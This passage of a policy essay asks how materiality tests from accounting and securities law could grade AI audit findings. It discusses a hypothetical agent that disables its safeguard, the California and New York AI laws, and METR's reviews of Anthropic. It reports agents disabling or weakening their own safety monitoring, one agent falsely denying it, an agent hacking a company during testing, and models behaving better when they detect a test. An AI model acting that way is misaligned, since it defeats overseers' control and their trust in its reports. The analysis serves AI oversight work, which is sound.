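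The result of the material-weakness test depends on what takes the place of a misstatement. If the serious error is an agent working unnoticed without its safeguard, it will almost certainly happen every month, and the fault is a material weakness. If the error is the $10 billion disaster, most accountants would call its 0.6% chance remote, so the fault is not a material weakness. Adding a monitor that restores the safeguard 95% of the time would cut failures from 500 a month to 25, but an agent that switches off the safeguard may switch off the monitor too, so the auditor would have to test both controls together.

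### Choosing the reader

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information check what leading AI developers claim about safety and security. They expect users, policymakers, investors and insurers to rely on the results. These readers make different decisions, and the two failures would not matter equally to all of them.

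A customer with 1,000 runs a month would expect one disabled safeguard every 20 months. On the assumptions above, its annual chance of a disaster is about 1 in 1.7 million, which it could sensibly ignore. But 10,000 such customers together account for all 500 failures a month. An auditor who judged materiality one customer at a time would never find the danger material.

The developer's board sees the total and can order a repair. But limited liability caps the losses of the developer's owners, so a board that served only those owners might reject a repair that was worth its cost to society as a whole. A safety regulator would count all the harm but might undervalue the agent's benefits, since it gets no credit for them.

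The public bears much of the risk but makes no decision about a particular release, so "important to a reasonable member of the public" is a very loose standard. People can find a frightening fact important without having to act on it. Justice Marshall tied the *TSC* test to a shareholder deciding how to vote, and the test in an AI audit also needs to be tied to a specific decision. The most suitable reader is someone who is responsible for everyone the product could harm and must decide whether the release goes ahead. This could be a regulator, or a board that agreed to judge findings as a regulator would. No securities case requires this choice, which rests on the view that harm to bystanders should count in full.

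Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its systems and practices, and a rare failure can affect each judgment differently. Two log entries of an agent disabling its safeguard disprove the claim "Our agent never disables its safeguard", however rare such failures are. They don't establish that the agent is too dangerous to sell, because that requires a standard for an acceptable failure rate. If the developer's safety staff never noticed the entries, the auditor has found a fault in the company's practices, even if the agent turns out to be harmless.

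The threshold for a material finding can also reasonably be lower when the response to it is less burdensome. If a material finding automatically blocked a release, auditors would hesitate to base one on two failures. They would have much less reason to hesitate if it required the board to respond in writing and pay for more tests. An audit standard should therefore specify the response along with the grade.

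### What "materially" means in new AI laws

*Frontier AI Auditing* does little to settle these choices. Its executive summary sets out four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out "materially significant deception by the auditee", but the summary gives no test for what is material. Two auditors at the same level could therefore disagree completely about the disabled safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit conclusions carry explicit conditions and lapse when those no longer hold, which would help with scale. An auditor could clear the agent for 20,000 runs a month, a volume at which one failure a month is likely, and reopen the matter if sales grew.

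California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers that train the largest AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The law defines a dozen terms, but not "materially". A court could borrow the *TSC* test, but it would have to decide whose judgment to use in place of the investor's, because a statement can violate the law even if nobody has bought anything.

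The definition of catastrophic risk limits the rule to foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The $10 billion disaster might qualify under the last of these. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. As under *Omnicare*, a developer that praised its safeguards without checking the test logs would have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable.

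SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the two disabled safeguards would probably not count. Most of the categories require death, injury or other harm. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some of them to incidents that cause actual harm. One category covers near misses in which a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. So a developer might have to report an agent that secretly disabled a safeguard during ordinary internal work, but not one that did so in such an evaluation.

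Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The penalties are small for companies of that size. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version first signed covered near misses more readily. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it defined a safety incident as an event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Two disabled safeguards might well have met that definition. The National Law Review reported that the earlier version also barred knowingly making materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents the Act required.

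Amendments in March 2026 brought the Act close to California's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's account, describes the same ban on materially false or misleading statements and the same exclusion for evaluations. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and that period can start when they have facts supporting a reasonable belief that one occurred. Fines start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations. The final Act has no third-party audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

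New York's financial regulator can write rules under the Act, so it could define "materially" without waiting for a court. That may be the quickest route to a definition, because private parties can't sue under the Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Investors' lawsuits produced most of the case law on materiality, and these laws will generate far fewer cases.

One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried that the ban gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. The required summaries and the good-faith exemption reduce this problem, but publishing a vague summary is still safer for a developer than publishing a specific figure such as "2 in 40,000".

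### What evaluators and developers have published

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the nearest thing to a working AI audit. Anthropic publishes reports on the danger from its own models and argues partly in terms of probability and magnitude. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". "Low" and "very unlikely" leave as much room for disagreement as "remote" does in accounting.

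In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the review in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that METR "Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Financial auditors have a standard way to report such a combination, which is to give a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on the controls. AI evaluators have no standard equivalent, so someone who reads only the word "low" will miss the more important finding about the evidence. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that conclusion may not hold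 for the next model.

METR reached a similarly divided view in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Such a threshold is useful for rare dangers because it can trigger a response while everyone still agrees that the danger is low.

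METR has also adopted a kind of materiality test for its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) told readers whether companies had removed any information that was "important to our conclusions". In May, METR (2026) promised a further review if Anthropic changed its report in ways that "materially affect our opinions". Here the evaluator is the reasonable reader. This works well for someone who only wants to know whether to trust METR's conclusion, but less well for a customer with a different decision to make, especially if evidence is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

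OpenAI has published incidents one by one. By mid-October, it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) summarized an earlier incident in which an agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, after which OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models.

Two cases from October closely resemble the hypothetical finding. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases without the number of runs, but they show that agents can disable safeguards outside a test. An auditor would therefore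 have less reason to dismiss the two failures in the hypothetical finding as a quirk of the test program.

More AI audits are coming, and they may begin before there are criteria for grading what they find. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor hired in December could therefore find the two disabled safeguards before anyone had settled what counts as a sound control.

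### Borrowing from a case about investors

*Matrixx* concerned what investors must allege to keep a lawsuit alive, so an auditor should not cite it as authority for calling a test failure material. The auditor can still use its reasoning, which arguably fits an AI audit better than it fits investors. The Court inferred that evidence cautious regulators would act on could also matter to investors, who want to make money. That inference is doubtful, but an auditor writing for a safety regulator doesn't need it.

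The difference in procedure is harder to answer, because an audit may be the last review before a release. The auditor should therefore make the grade provisional and state what would change it, such as evidence that a bug in the test program caused both failures.

### False alarms and discretion

If two failures in 40,000 runs can be material, auditors may report so many findings that boards stop reading them. In Anthropic's wider search, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flags, too many flags for a board to use.

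But a filter that is too narrow can miss serious failures. Anthropic's first, smaller scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A reasonable compromise is to search widely but limit what goes to the board. The auditor could agree with the developer beforehand on a short list of severe behaviors, such as disabling a safeguard or deceiving supervisors, and report a single instance only if it is on the list and passes a check for test errors. Someone would still have to judge unfamiliar kinds of failure.

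Critics of qualitative materiality worry about that judgment. In Acito and colleagues' study of accounting errors, companies often conceded that a qualitative factor counted against them but still called the error immaterial. AI auditors would have even more latitude. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also points out that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could check.

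Part of the answer is to set some numbers before testing starts. Suppose the board and the auditor agree that the agent may disable its safeguard at most 100 times a month, and that the tests must support this with 95% confidence. The new model clearly fails, and so does its predecessor, because 40,000 clean runs can't rule out 750 failures a month. A model would need 300,000 clean runs to pass, which is less than a day of planned use. Under this rule, a developer can't improve its grade by testing less, as it could if only observed failures counted. Someone still has to choose the limit of 100, but the board would do so before it knew which model would fail. A developer could also cheat by writing easy tests. One check, suggested by Cotra's wish for open evidence, is to publish the tests or show them to other experts.

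### Tests and real use

The two failures happened in a test, so the estimate of 500 a month could be too high or too low. If the auditor's scenarios made failure 100 times as likely as ordinary work does, the estimate falls to 5. If the agent detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual, the true figure could be well above 500.

California and New York sensibly don't require emergency reports of deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. A developer that had to report itself whenever a hard test elicited deception might switch to easier tests. But these results still matter to an auditor who is deciding whether a safeguard works.

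Tests are also not always isolated from the real world. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. A letter to Congress attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Mowshowitz includes it in a list of criticisms. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached outsiders, and a model has less reason for restraint if it believes everything around it is fake. But in future use, an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation could do the same damage without any bad intent.

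Auditors can partly close the gap with evidence from real or realistic use. OpenAI has tried simulating deployment to predict how a model will behave before release. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.5 and that the method can't measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages. The hypothetical failure rate is ten times that minimum, so the auditor could check it this way if the method worked as well for agents' runs as for messages.

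A gradual release would be more direct. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, then 100,000 closely watched runs for real customers should produce five disabled safeguards on average, and the chance of seeing none is under 1%. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. That record is good evidence about frequent failures, but a disaster with a 0.6% chance of happening in a year would probably not show up in it.

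### Who can overrule the auditor

An auditor with this much room for judgment needs to be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would probably have to step aside.

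Payment is only part of the problem. METR (2026) was not paid to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it neither vetoed nor redacted anything, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Under newer, stronger terms, six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Gyges still objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

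Companies pay their financial auditors too, but a regulator sets rules for those auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and experiments with other ways of paying auditors.

Rare disasters make this oversight more necessary, because an auditor's reputation would be a poor guide to the quality of its work. Suppose a careless auditor approves ten systems, each with a 0.6% annual chance of causing a disaster. There is about a 74% chance that none of them causes one within five years, in which case the auditor's record will look as good as a careful auditor's. The oversight body would therefore have to read the auditors' working papers and check how they graded findings like the two disabled safeguards.
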